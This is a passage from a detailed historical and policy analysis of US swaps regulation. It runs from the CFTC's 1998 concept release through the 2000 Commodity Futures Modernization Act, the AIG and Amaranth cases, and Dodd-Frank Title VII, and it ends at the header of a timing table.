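On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, issued a concept release, a document an agency uses to collect views before deciding whether to propose a rule. The release contained seventy-five questions and no proposed rule. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was open to loosening the exemption as well as tightening it. Any new restriction would need another round of public comment and would apply only to contracts made afterwards. Every existing exemption stayed in force in the meantime.

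Born's agency said it was asking mainly because the notional amount of the most common swaps and interest-rate options had reached $28.7 trillion by mid-1997, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994, and because losses had grown, even among large and supposedly expert users. One commissioner, Barbara Holum, agreed that a review was appropriate but dissented because she thought some questions concerned forms of regulation that might not suit an OTC market.

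On the day of the CFTC's release, the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC issued a *Joint Statement* expressing "grave concerns about this action" (Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt, 1998). They doubted that the CFTC had jurisdiction and worried that its questions would make the legal status of some swaps less certain.

The objection that the CFTC's questions could threaten swap contracts had some substance. The SEC argued that the CFTC could attach conditions to an exemption only if swaps were futures or commodity options. This was a weak complaint about ordinary interest-rate swaps, because the 1993 exemption had carried the same implication and the market had grown enormously under it. But it was serious for swaps tied to shares or corporate credit, because if those were futures, the ban on single-stock futures might apply, and the CFTC had no power to lift it. A short law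 confirming that such swaps were enforceable would have met the objection and allowed Born's review to continue.

The three officials wanted the review to stop. In June 1998, a White House budget analyst wrote that their agencies had drafted a law to prohibit CFTC rulemaking until after fiscal year 2000, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. In July, Brooksley Born told a House committee that a pending bill would also stop her agency, the CFTC, from acting in market emergencies (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). A week later, she raised similar concerns about the Treasury's proposal.

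### Long-Term Capital Management and the stay

The emergency came in September, while the CFTC was still collecting comments. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment pool for institutions and the very rich, that borrowed heavily to profit from small differences in price. Lockwood puts its capital at $4.7 billion, its debts at $125 billion and its derivatives exposure at more than $1 trillion. When Russia defaulted on its domestic bonds, prices moved in ways the fund had not modelled, and Russian banks failed to honour contracts LTCM had bought as protection. The fund lost $4.4 billion, about $3 billion of it on derivatives. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for fourteen banks to put $3.6 billion into the fund.

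LTCM's trading partners included some of the world's most sophisticated institutions, and many of them did not know how much they stood to lose if the fund failed. Their lack of information bears directly on Born's questions about reporting. Rules for swaps would have addressed only part of the problem, because LTCM had also borrowed heavily from lenders who asked too little about its other debts.

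The New York Fed decided that this fire sale might affect the wider financial system. Soon afterward, Greenspan told Congress that a central bank should not be concerned with a fire sale that only moved wealth between sophisticated players and left the wider system unaffected.

In October, after the rescue, Congress enacted the stay that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had requested. The stay, part of a spending act, limited CFTC rulemaking on swaps until 30 March 1999 and froze the legal status of existing contracts. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, also asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study the market. The group's members were the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, so three of the four led agencies that had opposed Born's review.

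The stay expired on schedule. Born left in June 1999, and her successor, William Rainer, joined the other three in a unanimous report that November. Two weeks before the report appeared, a White House economist wrote that the agencies had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences (Williams 1999, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*).

### Did the study answer the questions?

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets delivered the promised study about a year after the two chairmen asked for it. The group found "no compelling evidence of problems involving bilateral swap agreements" that would justify regulation under the Commodity Exchange Act, and recommended that Congress exclude most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Act.

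The group answered Born well on market structure. She had asked eight questions about clearing houses, which stand between the two parties to a trade and absorb the loss if one defaults. The group concluded that clearing could make the system safer but would concentrate risk, so it recommended allowing clearing houses under a federal regulator or an approved foreign one. It also proposed dropping the bar on standard contracts and excluding electronic trading systems whose members traded only for themselves.

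Born had asked whether traders could use swaps to manipulate prices. The group reasoned that they mostly could not, because most swaps settle in cash against rates from very large markets. It declined to extend the exclusion to farm products, metals and other commodities in finite supply, where people had tried to corner the market before. The distinction was sensible, though the group supported it with argument and past examples rather than data on swap trading.

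The Working Group said little about protecting customers. Thirteen of the CFTC's seventy-five questions concerned sales practices, and the agency had cited a GAO count of 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. The GAO had found concerns about how dealers sold the product in 209 of those cases, which involved losses of about $3.2 billion. About half of the users it surveyed believed that their dealer owed them some kind of special duty in at least some transactions, while dealer groups thought each side should protect its own interests. The Working Group replied that sophisticated parties "simply do not require the same protections" as retail investors. It did not discuss the GAO's count, Procter & Gamble or Orange County.

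For capital, record-keeping and reporting, the group relied mainly on what it called private counterparty discipline, the care firms take in choosing whom they trade with. That discipline had recently failed among the firms that traded with LTCM. The group repeated one recommendation from its study of the fund, that regulators should receive more information about the unregulated affiliates of securities and futures firms. Greenspan declined to endorse even this, although he deferred to the agencies responsible. For dealers that belonged to insurance, finance or energy companies, the group recommended "continued monitoring" rather than legislation, and did not explain how officials would monitor firms that had no duty to report to them.

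The finding of "no compelling evidence" therefore needs careful reading. It had some basis, since bank supervisors could examine the banks that did much of the dealing, and the market had come through 1994 and 1998 without a general collapse. But Born had wanted comments that would generate data on how the market worked and who used it. The Working Group relied on published statistics about the market's size and added no new figures on who owed what to whom. It settled the legal status of swaps but left her questions about information largely unanswered.

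### What Congress changed in December 2000

The CFTC could have carried out much of this advice itself. In rules published on 13 December 2000, the CFTC (2000) was revising its exemption as the group had advised. It had proposed to drop the bar on standard contracts and to stop parties from cancelling a swap merely because the swap failed to meet a condition of the exemption. But the agency still could not protect swaps tied to individual stocks, and a later commission could have reversed its changes.

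Congress made the exclusion of swaps more permanent with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000. The House had passed an earlier bill in October, by 377 votes to 4 according to Lockwood, after three committees had each marked up a version. Negotiators introduced the final text on 14 December, and Congress folded it into a large spending act that became law a week later.

Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, found that it generally followed the Working Group, with some important differences. For financial swaps between eligible parties, the main changes were these:

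| | 1993 exemption | 2000 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the terms | The CFTC, by a new rule | Congress, by a new statute |
| Standard, interchangeable contracts | Not covered | Excluded from futures law |
| Electronic trading among many parties | Not covered | Excluded if the parties trade for their own account |
| Clearing houses | Not covered | Allowed, under a federal regulator that the operator chooses |
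| Fraud and manipulation | The CFTC kept its powers | Futures law no longer applies; the SEC can pursue fraud in swaps tied to securities |

The list of excluded subjects covered much more than interest rates and currencies. As Kloner explained, it included any "credit risk or measure", so it covered credit default swaps, in which one party pays the other if a borrower or bond defaults. Congress also removed swaps from the legal definition of a security. Energy and metals were placed in a separate, partly exempt category.

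A party that lost money on a swap might also try to escape the contract under state law. Many states had laws against gambling and bucket shops, businesses that took bets on prices without buying or selling anything. A swap can resemble such a bet because one side pays the other when a rate moves. On the Working Group's advice, Congress pre-empted these laws for the excluded swaps. This made the contracts safer to sign, and it also kept states from using their gambling laws to reach a market that federal futures law no longer covered.

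The Act left out the group's one recommendation about information. Jickling noted that it contained no provision requiring disclosure by unregulated derivatives dealers. It also had no sunset clause for swaps, although Congress must periodically renew the CFTC. The market grew several times larger under these terms over the next eight years.

### Changed beliefs or industry pressure

Lockwood attributes the outcome to a change in how officials thought about risk. In the early 1990s, many of them saw derivatives as a danger to the whole financial system. Gerald Corrigan, then president of the New York Fed, told bankers in 1992 that he struggled to see why so many borrowers needed swaps, and added, "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is." By the end of the decade, the prevailing view was that swaps moved risk to those best able to bear it. Officials who held that view could treat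 each loss as the fault of a rogue trader or a careless board. Lockwood's evidence is what regulators wrote and said in public, and she acknowledges that it cannot show what they privately believed.

Other accounts put more weight on the industry. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, whom Lockwood cites, argues that dealers designed their standard contract to avoid federal regulation and state common law. Firms also opposed Born's review directly. Their trade group, the Securities Industry Association, set out its disagreement in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a letter sent on the last day for comments. American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone* reports warnings from executives and officials that CFTC oversight could drive the business overseas. The warning was credible because Britain had made these contracts enforceable in 1986 and much of the trade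 could move to London.

The two explanations are hard to separate, even in one person's case. By 1994 Corrigan had moved to Goldman Sachs, and he told Congress that he could think of little that new laws would usefully add. Lockwood leaves open whether the new job or better risk management had changed his mind. Rivalry between agencies probably mattered too, since a ruling that swaps were futures would have given the CFTC a market that the SEC and the bank regulators considered theirs.

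Legal certainty cannot explain the whole Act, because Congress could have made swaps enforceable without giving up oversight of them. The Working Group had proposed a rule that nobody could escape a swap merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Congress could have enacted that rule, extended it to swaps tied to stocks, and let the CFTC keep the power to ask dealers for reports. The decision to give up oversight as well makes sense only if officials thought the reports would be of little use or dealers did not want to file them.

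## How the swaps market grew and where the risk collected

When the Commodity Futures Modernization Act became law in the last days of 2000, the notional amount of all OTC derivatives in the world was $95.2 trillion, according to *Derivatives markets* (Jeanneau, 2001), an article for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which collects figures from the big dealers twice a year. By the end of June 2008 it was $683.7 trillion, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008). *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (Stout, 2011) gives a later figure of $672 trillion for the same year. On either figure, the market grew about sevenfold in seven and a half years, or roughly 30% a year.

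These notional amounts overstate the risk because they never change hands. In the earlier example of a $10 million swap, if the floating rate rose to 8% with four years left, the company could expect $200,000 a year from its bank, so replacing the contract would cost it at most $800,000. The BIS adds up these replacement costs across all contracts and calls the total "gross market value". It was $3.2 trillion at the end of 2000 and $20.4 trillion in June 2008.

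Even gross market value overstates what firms could lose, because two dealers often owe each other money on different swaps and can set one debt against the other. After this netting, Jeanneau's figure for the end of 2000 falls to about $1.1 trillion. In *OTC derivatives market activity rose in second half of 2007*, Langton (2008) reported an equivalent figure of $3.3 trillion for the end of 2007. Over those seven years, the notional amount grew sixfold, while the net amount that dealers and their customers owed one another only tripled.

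| | Notional amount, all OTC derivatives | Gross market value | Notional amount, credit default swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | $95.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion | No separate count |
| End of 2007 | $596 trillion | $15 trillion | $58 trillion |
| June 2008 | $683.7 trillion | $20.4 trillion | About $57 trillion |
| End of 2008 | $592 trillion | $33.9 trillion | $42 trillion |

The last row shows that the notional amount, the usual measure, can be badly misleading. It fell by 13% in the second half of 2008, while gross market value rose by two-thirds, according to BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the second half of 2008*. Prices had moved so much that a smaller stock of contracts represented much larger debts.

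Credit default swaps grew faster than the rest. When Congress excluded them from futures law, the BIS's regular survey did not count them separately, and Jeanneau could cite only market reports that credit derivatives had recently grown rapidly. Comparable figures begin at the end of 2004, when the notional amount was $6.4 trillion. Three years later it was nine times as large. It fell for the first time on record in the first half of 2008, by 1%, because dealers cancelled offsetting contracts.

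It is hard to say how much of this growth the exclusion caused. The market had been growing by roughly 20% a year since 1995, and the rate rose to 33% a year between 2004 and 2007, according to Investment Executive's *Strong growth in global OTC derivatives markets*. But trading on the regulated exchanges also grew quickly. Between 2000 and 2008, the notional amount of OTC contracts rose by 522%, while the number of financial futures traded on exchanges rose by 425% worldwide and 599% in North America, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. The comparison is rough because it sets amounts outstanding against contracts traded, but it suggests that much of the demand would have existed under any law. The BIS figures are also global, so a US statute can explain only part of the growth.

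### How the risk built up unseen

In a credit default swap on a $100 million bond, the buyer might pay the seller $2 million a year. If the bond defaults and is then worth $30 million, the seller pays the buyer the $70 million difference. This resembles insurance, except that the buyer doesn't have to own the bond and the law did not require the seller to hold reserves as an insurer must.

Suppose a pension fund owns such a bond and buys protection from dealer A. Dealer A does not want the risk, so it buys the same protection from dealer B, and dealer B buys it from an insurance group. There are now three contracts with a combined notional amount of $300 million, but only one $100 million risk, and the insurance group has it. Both dealers are hedged as long as the insurance group can pay. If it can't, dealer B still owes dealer A, and dealer A still owes the pension fund.

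As the Congressional Research Service explains, neither dealers nor their customers had to disclose OTC trades, so regulators had very little information about prices, volumes or individual positions. The BIS survey would have included the dealers' contracts in its totals without showing where the chain ended. An examiner at dealer A would have seen a hedge with dealer B and probably been satisfied. Somebody would have had to examine dealer B's books as well, possibly in another country, to find the insurance group, and every dealer's books to find that a dozen other chains ended at the same group.

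Most of the chains ran through the same few firms. The Congressional Research Service found that some 20 or 30 institutions made up virtually the whole dealer market. Greenberger (2011), in *Implementation of Title VII of the Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection*, cites an OCC finding that five banks controlled 98% of it. That figure probably describes only US commercial banks, which the OCC's reports cover, but US commercial banks alone held derivatives with a notional amount of $200.4 trillion at the end of 2008, according to the OCC (2009). This concentration is convenient in ordinary times because customers can always find a dealer. But if one dealer's ability to pay is in doubt, so is a large share of the whole market's hedges.

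Greenberger, who had worked under Brooksley Born at the CFTC and campaigned for tighter rules, stresses that the law did not require sellers of protection to hold capital or collateral against their promises. Many buyers negotiated for collateral, but a seller with a top credit rating could often agree to post little or nothing at first and a great deal if conditions worsened. Selling protection on these terms produced immediate income at almost no visible cost until conditions worsened and the seller needed large amounts of cash.

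Credit default swaps also removed a natural limit on how much people could bet on mortgages. Banks had been packaging mortgages into bonds, and slices of those bonds into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), in which some investors took the first losses and others the last. A synthetic CDO contained credit default swaps on mortgage securities that somebody else owned, rather than the securities themselves, so bankers could base several CDOs on the same securities. The hedge fund manager John Paulson made about $15 billion by betting against the mortgage market in this way, by Greenberger's account, and other investors had to be on the losing side.

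### AIG: from protection to collapse

American International Group (AIG), one of the largest insurance companies in the world, sold credit default swaps through its Financial Products unit. These included about $79 billion of protection on mortgage-related securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to establish the causes of the crisis. AIG did not have to set aside capital for the swaps, and the commission found that its senior managers did not know the contracts' terms and risks.

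The collateral terms of AIG's swaps mattered more than the eventual defaults. AIG had agreed to hand over collateral when the securities it protected lost market value, and to hand over more if rating agencies lowered its own credit rating. If the market price of a $100 million CDO fell to $80 million, AIG could owe the swap's buyer $20 million in collateral. If the price fell to $40 million, the total rose to $60 million. AIG had to find this money even if the CDO had not missed a payment.

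Prices did fall about that far. Goldman Sachs had $22.1 billion of credit default swaps outstanding with AIG in November 2008. It had already received $8.4 billion in collateral on $13.9 billion of them, reflecting AIG's own estimate that the underlying CDOs had lost 60% of their value.

As the housing market sank, buyers of protection demanded more and more collateral from AIG through the summer of 2008. The payments weakened AIG, which made a downgrade of its credit rating more likely. A downgrade would trigger further demands. It would also oblige AIG to honour promises to buy short-term debt from investors, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bailout of AIG*. On 15 September all three big rating agencies lowered AIG's rating, which set off demands for another $20 billion, as Life Insurance International's *Countering criticism of the Federal* reports. The investment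 bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy the same day. AIG owned valuable insurance businesses, but it could not quickly turn them into $20 billion of cash, and few lenders wanted to take the risk.

Credit default swaps were only part of AIG's trouble. Its insurance subsidiaries had lent out bonds in exchange for cash and invested much of the cash in mortgage securities. When the borrowers returned the bonds and wanted their cash back, those securities had lost value. By 16 September, AIG had lost roughly $50 billion on swaps and securities lending combined, with similar losses from each.

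On 16 September the Federal Reserve approved an $85 billion emergency loan to AIG. Further steps by the Federal Reserve and the Treasury brought the aid authorised for the company to $182.3 billion, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011). This total is the amount the government was prepared to commit and does not measure its losses.

Part of the money went to AIG's trading partners. Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent to a new company, Maiden Lane III, which bought CDOs from more than a dozen major financial institutions. The arrangement settled the $13.9 billion portion of Goldman Sachs's swaps. Goldman said it refused to accept less than full value because it had sold matching protection to its own clients and had to pay them in full. This explanation closely matches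 the chain from dealer A to the insurance group. Goldman also said it had bought protection against a default by AIG itself, which would have passed at least some of the loss on to another seller.

### The case that the 2000 Act caused the crisis

In 2011 the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 legislation "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". It said OTC derivatives did damage in three ways. Credit default swaps made investors more willing to buy securities backed by risky mortgages, which encouraged lenders to make more of those mortgages. Synthetic CDOs multiplied the losses by allowing many bets on the same securities. When housing prices collapsed, AIG's failure and the many contracts that nobody could see added to the panic.

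Stout, a law professor at UCLA, went further and argued that the Act was the primary cause. By her account, courts applying the common law treated a derivative that hedged no real risk as a wager and refused to enforce it. Speculators therefore moved to organised exchanges, whose members guaranteed one another's contracts through clearinghouses, and federal futures law kept them there for most of the twentieth century. In her view, Congress removed a restraint in 2000 that had worked for generations, and enormous speculation and then a crisis followed.

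Her best evidence is the size of the subprime mortgage market. In 2007, US mortgages to borrowers with poor credit totaled about $1.3 trillion. Even if all of them had become worthless, the loss would have been far smaller than the damage that followed, which included nearly $11 trillion in lost household wealth. Something must have magnified the shock, and she argues that it was derivatives, since speculators can write $10 trillion of contracts on a $1 trillion market.

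But ordinary borrowing can also magnify a shock, as three of the Commission's four Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), argue in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. Some of the firms that failed had $35 of assets for every $1 of their own capital, so a 3% fall in the value of those assets was enough to wipe out that capital. They had also borrowed much of the money overnight and had to borrow it again the next day. Investors had underpriced the risk of commercial property and corporate debt as well as subprime loans. With so much debt on so many assets, mortgage losses could bring down large banks even without swaps.

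The dissenters add that synthetic CDOs are zero-sum, since for every investor who lost on one, another gained the same amount. This is true of the payments but leaves out some of the harm. Paulson's $15 billion did nothing to support the institutions on the other side of bets like his, which had depositors, lenders and trading partners.

### Swaps were already largely exempt

By Stout's own figures, the OTC market had reached about $88 trillion by the end of 1999, before the 2000 Act. She notes that most of it was interest-rate swaps and other contracts already exempt from the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC had exempted most of these swaps in 1993, so the 2000 Act mainly gave them a firmer legal footing and let dealers standardise them. Interest-rate contracts still made up about 70% of the notional amount at the end of 2008, but Hennessey and colleagues say that derivatives unrelated to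 credit did not contribute to the crisis in any meaningful way.

Two of the disasters Stout cites, Orange County and Long-Term Capital Management, also happened before 2000, so they are better evidence for the broader claim that loosening the law from 1989 onward was dangerous than for a claim about one statute.

The Act probably mattered most for credit default swaps, whose legal status the CFTC could not fully secure on its own. Without the legal certainty that Congress provided, AIG might have been more cautious and sold less protection, or it might have sold the same amount under English law.

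The Act also took away the CFTC's power to demand reports without new authority from Congress. Repealing the Act would not by itself have produced any information, since the 1993 exemption had required no reports either. But under the exemption, the CFTC could have demanded them when the market for credit default swaps began to multiply after 2004. It might well have done nothing with that power, given that Born's successor had joined the other agencies in recommending the exclusion. Still, the loss of that option seems to me the most defensible criticism of the Act.

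### AIG had a federal supervisor

AIG owned a savings bank, so the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency for such banks, supervised the whole group. The exclusion of swaps did not remove that authority. Hennessey and colleagues attribute AIG's failure partly to ineffective regulation and supervision, which is different from saying that AIG had no supervisor. AIG's securities lending is also hard to reconcile with Stout's account, because it lost about as much as the swaps did and took place in insurance companies that state regulators supervised.

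The Commission's majority conceded much of this. It wrote that regulators "had ample power in many arenas" to protect the financial system "and they chose not to use it". The SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, the New York Fed could have restrained Citigroup, and the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending. The majority considered the Federal Reserve's failure to set those standards the prime example of the problem.

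However, an agency built to supervise savings banks was poorly placed to judge a portfolio of credit default swaps. It could ask AIG for its positions, but it had no market-wide reports to compare them with and could not easily have learned how many dealers were relying on AIG at once. Jurisdiction over the firm was a partial substitute for oversight of the market. It might have caught AIG's lack of reserves, but it would have been much less useful for tracing the chains of exposure.

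### The mortgage losses came first

The exclusion does little to explain the housing losses. Lenders made bad mortgages, rating agencies gave high grades to the securities built from them, and banks bought those securities with borrowed money, none of which required swaps. According to the Commission, Lehman held property and property-related securities worth more than four times its total equity, and a firm in that position can fail without writing any derivatives.

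Comparisons across countries support the same conclusion. Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles, some of them worse than the American one, and large financial firms failed in several European countries with stricter rules than the United States. In the US, the bank Wachovia nearly failed after a run by its lenders, even though the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all supervised it. Hennessey and colleagues call this kind of failure a common shock and compare it to food poisoning, in which people fall ill together because they ate the same thing. The Commission's fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, also saw mortgages as the cause, but blamed US housing policy for them.

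Credit default swaps probably made the housing losses somewhat larger, because investors who could buy protection from AIG were willing to hold more mortgage securities. The size of this effect is unclear. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that losses on synthetic CDOs were small compared with losses on ordinary mortgage holdings, and that some large banks used these derivatives to reduce their risk.

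### What officials could not see in September 2008

The exclusion explains the panic much better. Hennessey and colleagues reject the claim that derivatives caused the crisis, but they list the risk of contagion among its ten essential causes. By contagion they mean that one firm's failure directly damages the firms it owes money to, as distinct from many firms being hit by the same shock. AIG is one of their main examples. Officials feared that its default would force other institutions to write down their assets and rush to find new hedges in a falling market, leading to more failures.

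The dissenters also observe that officials are more likely to rescue a firm when they are unsure how much others would lose from its failure. In their account, officials had little information about who depended on AIG. Rescuing it unnecessarily would waste public money and provoke outrage, but the global financial system could collapse if they wrongly let it fail, so a rescue was the safer choice.

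Banks faced the same uncertainty about each other. The Congressional Research Service judged that the lack of transparency in the over-the-counter market appeared to have worsened fears about losses and made banks less willing to lend. A reasonably healthy bank could lose its funding because lenders couldn't tell whether its hedges depended on a firm that was about to fail.

Some of these fears turned out to be exaggerated. The Cato Institute points out that neither the settlement of credit default swaps on Lehman's debt nor the liquidation of Lehman's own derivatives disrupted markets. This is a good objection to the claim that swaps spread catastrophic losses, but it makes the lack of information look worse. If most firms could absorb Lehman's default, officials and lenders might have learned this beforehand from reports on the firms' positions, and it would have calmed them.

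Officials did not have those reports. According to the Commission, they believed financial firms had spread risk widely when it had become concentrated. One month before Lehman collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman's derivatives. Ten years earlier, the CFTC had asked the public whether dealers should have to keep records and file reports, and Congress had stopped it from acting on the answers.

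## How swaps and energy trading were brought back under regulation

Congress reversed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in two steps. In May 2008, twenty months after the market failure that prompted the change, it gave the CFTC power over the main electronic market for energy contracts. In July 2010, twenty-two months after Lehman Brothers failed, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, whose Title VII covers nearly every kind of swap. The last of Title VII's requirements did not apply until 2022.

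### The "Enron loophole"

The 2000 Act put energy and metals in a middle category, regulated more lightly than farm products but not excluded as fully as financial swaps. As Jickling explained in *The Enron Loophole* (2008), large traders in this category could escape most regulation by arranging a swap privately or by trading on an electronic market open only to large commercial firms. The President's Working Group had advised against excluding commodities in finite supply, which include natural gas.

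Enron, an energy trading company that collapsed in 2001, was among the firms that asked for these provisions, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007). Among electronic markets, the IntercontinentalExchange (ICE) gained the most. It handled natural gas contracts with a notional amount of $2.7 trillion in 2007. ICE had to keep trading records, and the laws against fraud and price manipulation still applied to its traders. The CFTC could also demand information from it through a "special call". But ICE had no duty to monitor trading or to limit how much one trader could hold, and the CFTC received no daily reports of traders' holdings.

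ICE's main competitor, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), had all of these duties and employed nearly sixty people to carry them out. If a trader held more than 12,000 gas contracts for a single month, NYMEX reviewed the position and could order the trader to cut it. In the last three days before a contract expired, the limit was 1,000. ICE's main gas swap took its final price from the NYMEX future, so a trader could make the same bet in either place.

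### Amaranth's gas positions

In 2006 Amaranth Advisors, a hedge fund with about $8 billion, bought natural gas for winter delivery and sold it for summer delivery, betting that the gap between the two prices would widen. At times it held 100,000 contracts for a single month, equal to about 5% of the gas the United States used in a year. A one-cent change in price changed the value of a position that size by $10 million.

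NYMEX reviewed Amaranth's holdings almost every month but let them grow, several times raising the level at which it would step in. The Senate investigators thought, with hindsight, that it should have acted sooner, but they also found that it had only part of the data. On 24 July, NYMEX could see that Amaranth had bought 24,136 contracts for October, but not that the fund had sold 21,881 on ICE, which left its real position close to zero. For January, Amaranth held 25,605 contracts on ICE on top of the 48,692 that NYMEX could see. NYMEX could not have estimated the fund's full position from its own data, because the ICE trades sometimes offset the visible ones and sometimes added to them.

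In early August, NYMEX decided that Amaranth's bet against the September price was too large. The fund had sold 53,979 September futures on the exchange. Over four days of telephone calls, NYMEX officials told it to reduce the position, and by 11 August it had fallen to about 22,000, a level they called comfortable. Meanwhile, Amaranth had replaced the futures with swaps on ICE, and it soon began to add more. When the September contract expired on 29 August, the fund had sold a net 104,707 contracts across the two markets, up from 70,953 in late July.

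The fund's traders knew that the exempt market had fewer limits and less monitoring. In April its lead gas trader had written that "one thing that's nice is there are no expiration limits" on ICE. When he predicted that the CFTC would ask about a jump in the September price, another trader replied, "Until they monitor swaps no big deal." The dated order, the dated move to the other market and the written reason together are very strong evidence of avoidance.

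From late August to mid-September, Amaranth's gas positions lost more than $2 billion, and the fund had to sell everything it owned. The subcommittee's majority held it responsible for inflated winter prices, which utilities absorbed or passed on in heating bills. The minority staff thought Amaranth might at times have followed the market instead of driving it, and that prices might have fallen in September because the hurricane season was ending quietly and forecasters expected a warm winter. Williams (2007), testifying for the GAO in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, also found it difficult to separate the effect of trading on energy prices from the effects of everything else that had changed.

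The minority staff still joined in recommending that Congress regulate ICE like NYMEX. Their reason was that the CFTC's reports on large traders became less accurate as more trading moved to exempt markets. This is the better argument, and it holds regardless of who moved the price or whether Amaranth lost money.

### Why energy came back before the crash

In October 2007 the CFTC asked Congress for more power over the exempt electronic markets, in a report prepared in consultation with the President's Working Group (CFTC 2007). It wanted position reports from large traders, limits on position size, a requirement that the markets police themselves, and authority to act in emergencies. Congress put these measures into a farm bill and enacted it over the President's veto on 22 May 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Reauthorization*.

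The new powers applied to any "significant price discovery contract", meaning one whose price matters outside its own market. The CFTC had to consider whether a contract took its settlement price from a regulated exchange, whether traders could profit from price differences between the two markets, whether it traded in large volumes, and whether others used its price as a reference. The CFTC (2009) first used these powers on 24 July 2009, for ICE's main gas contract. ICE registered with the agency three days later, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *ICE agrees to be regulated after CFTC ruling on gas contract* (2009) reported. This was 8.6 years after the 2000 Act and almost three years after Amaranth's collapse.

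Several things made this easier than regulating swaps as a whole. The evidence was unusually good because the 2000 Act still required ICE to keep records, so Senate investigators could obtain millions of trades and compare them with NYMEX's notes of its telephone calls. A regulated product served the same purpose, which made the difference in treatment hard to defend. Utilities and households might have overpaid, and they were far more sympathetic than the losing party to a credit default swap. Only one exempt energy market had trading volume comparable to that of the regulated exchanges, so Congress was in practice writing rules for one company.

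The position of the other agencies probably mattered as much. In 1998 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had opposed the CFTC's attempt even to ask questions about swaps, but in 2007 the CFTC could tell Congress that it had consulted them. The CFTC was also due for reauthorisation, so Congress could include the proposal in that bill.

Even so, Congress did not act until after Amaranth collapsed. The same Senate subcommittee had recommended regulating the electronic markets in June 2006, three months before the collapse.

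The 2008 law did not cover energy swaps that two parties arranged privately. The CFTC had argued that these swaps had little effect on prices elsewhere, and that their varied terms would make reports on them costly to interpret. Jickling was unconvinced, because the major dealers in these swaps also traded on NYMEX, and the CFTC was regulating ICE because of the same kind of overlap. The minority staff had warned that stricter rules for ICE might push traders into private deals, where officials could see even less, and this remained possible until Title VII.

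### The five duties in Title VII

Dodd-Frank became law on 21 July 2010. Title VII repealed the exclusions of 2000 and replaced them with five main duties: reporting, clearing, collateral for uncleared trades, trading on platforms and registration of dealers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* describes the aim as modelling the swaps market on the futures exchanges.

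The reporting duty is the broadest. For every swap, someone must send the details to a swap data repository, a database registered with a regulator, or to the regulator itself. The CFTC's rules require data when the parties make the swap and throughout its life. The public can see prices and amounts but not the parties' names, which regulators can see. Under the SEC's proposal, regulators would also learn how the parties value the contract. In the earlier example of a chain of swaps that ended at an insurance group, an official with complete repository records could find every swap in which the group had sold protection and add them up.

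Clearing moves the risk of default from the traders to a clearing house. To protect itself, the clearing house collects a deposit called initial margin when the swap begins. At the end of each day it revalues the contract, and whoever has lost money must pay. Suppose the insurance group has sold protection on a $100 million bond, and on Monday the contract moves $3 million against it. The group must pay $3 million before trading resumes, or its broker may close the position. A seller can still lose a lot of money, but it has to cover its losses each day, so it cannot let them build up for years and then fail to pay.

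Some swaps are too unusual to clear. A clearing house needs a reliable price every day, and before the agencies require clearing for a class of swaps, they must consider whether there is enough trading and price data. When swaps aren't cleared, dealers and other large participants have to collect collateral directly from each other. This rule probably fits AIG's case best, since AIG had put up no initial margin because of its top credit rating. Much of the protection it sold was on complicated mortgage securities, and a clearing house might well have refused those swaps. Without a collateral rule for uncleared swaps, firms would also have had a reason to add an odd term to an ordinary swap so that nobody could clear it.

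Customers in the old market had trouble comparing prices because only the dealers had complete information. On the $10 million interest-rate swap described earlier, a company that agrees to pay 6.05% when another dealer would have accepted 6% loses $5,000 a year. Title VII therefore requires that swaps subject to clearing also trade on an exchange or a "swap execution facility", a platform where many participants can respond to one another's bids and offers. The Senate Banking Committee's draft had required platforms to show prices before a trade. Congress dropped the explicit reference, partly because it did not suit some brokers' business. The CFTC then proposed a rule requiring visible prices for many trades.

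Finally, swap dealers have to register, hold capital and keep records of their swaps business. Under a joint rule of May 2012, a firm is a dealer if its swap dealing exceeds $8 billion in notional amount in a year. A firm that isn't a dealer can still count as a "major swap participant", for example if it has more than $1 billion of current exposure not covered by collateral, or $3 billion for interest-rate or currency swaps. AIG would very likely have fallen into one of these groups, and regulators would then have supervised it for its swaps as well as for owning a savings bank.

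### When each duty began

Most of Title VII was due to take effect on 16 July 2011. Two days earlier, the CFTC (2011) postponed many of the duties because it had not finished the rules. The table shows how many years passed between each of three events and the start of each duty: the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (21 December 2000), Lehman's bankruptcy (15 September 2008) and the signing of Dodd-Frank.

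| Date | What happened | Since the 2000 Act | Since Lehman | Since Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
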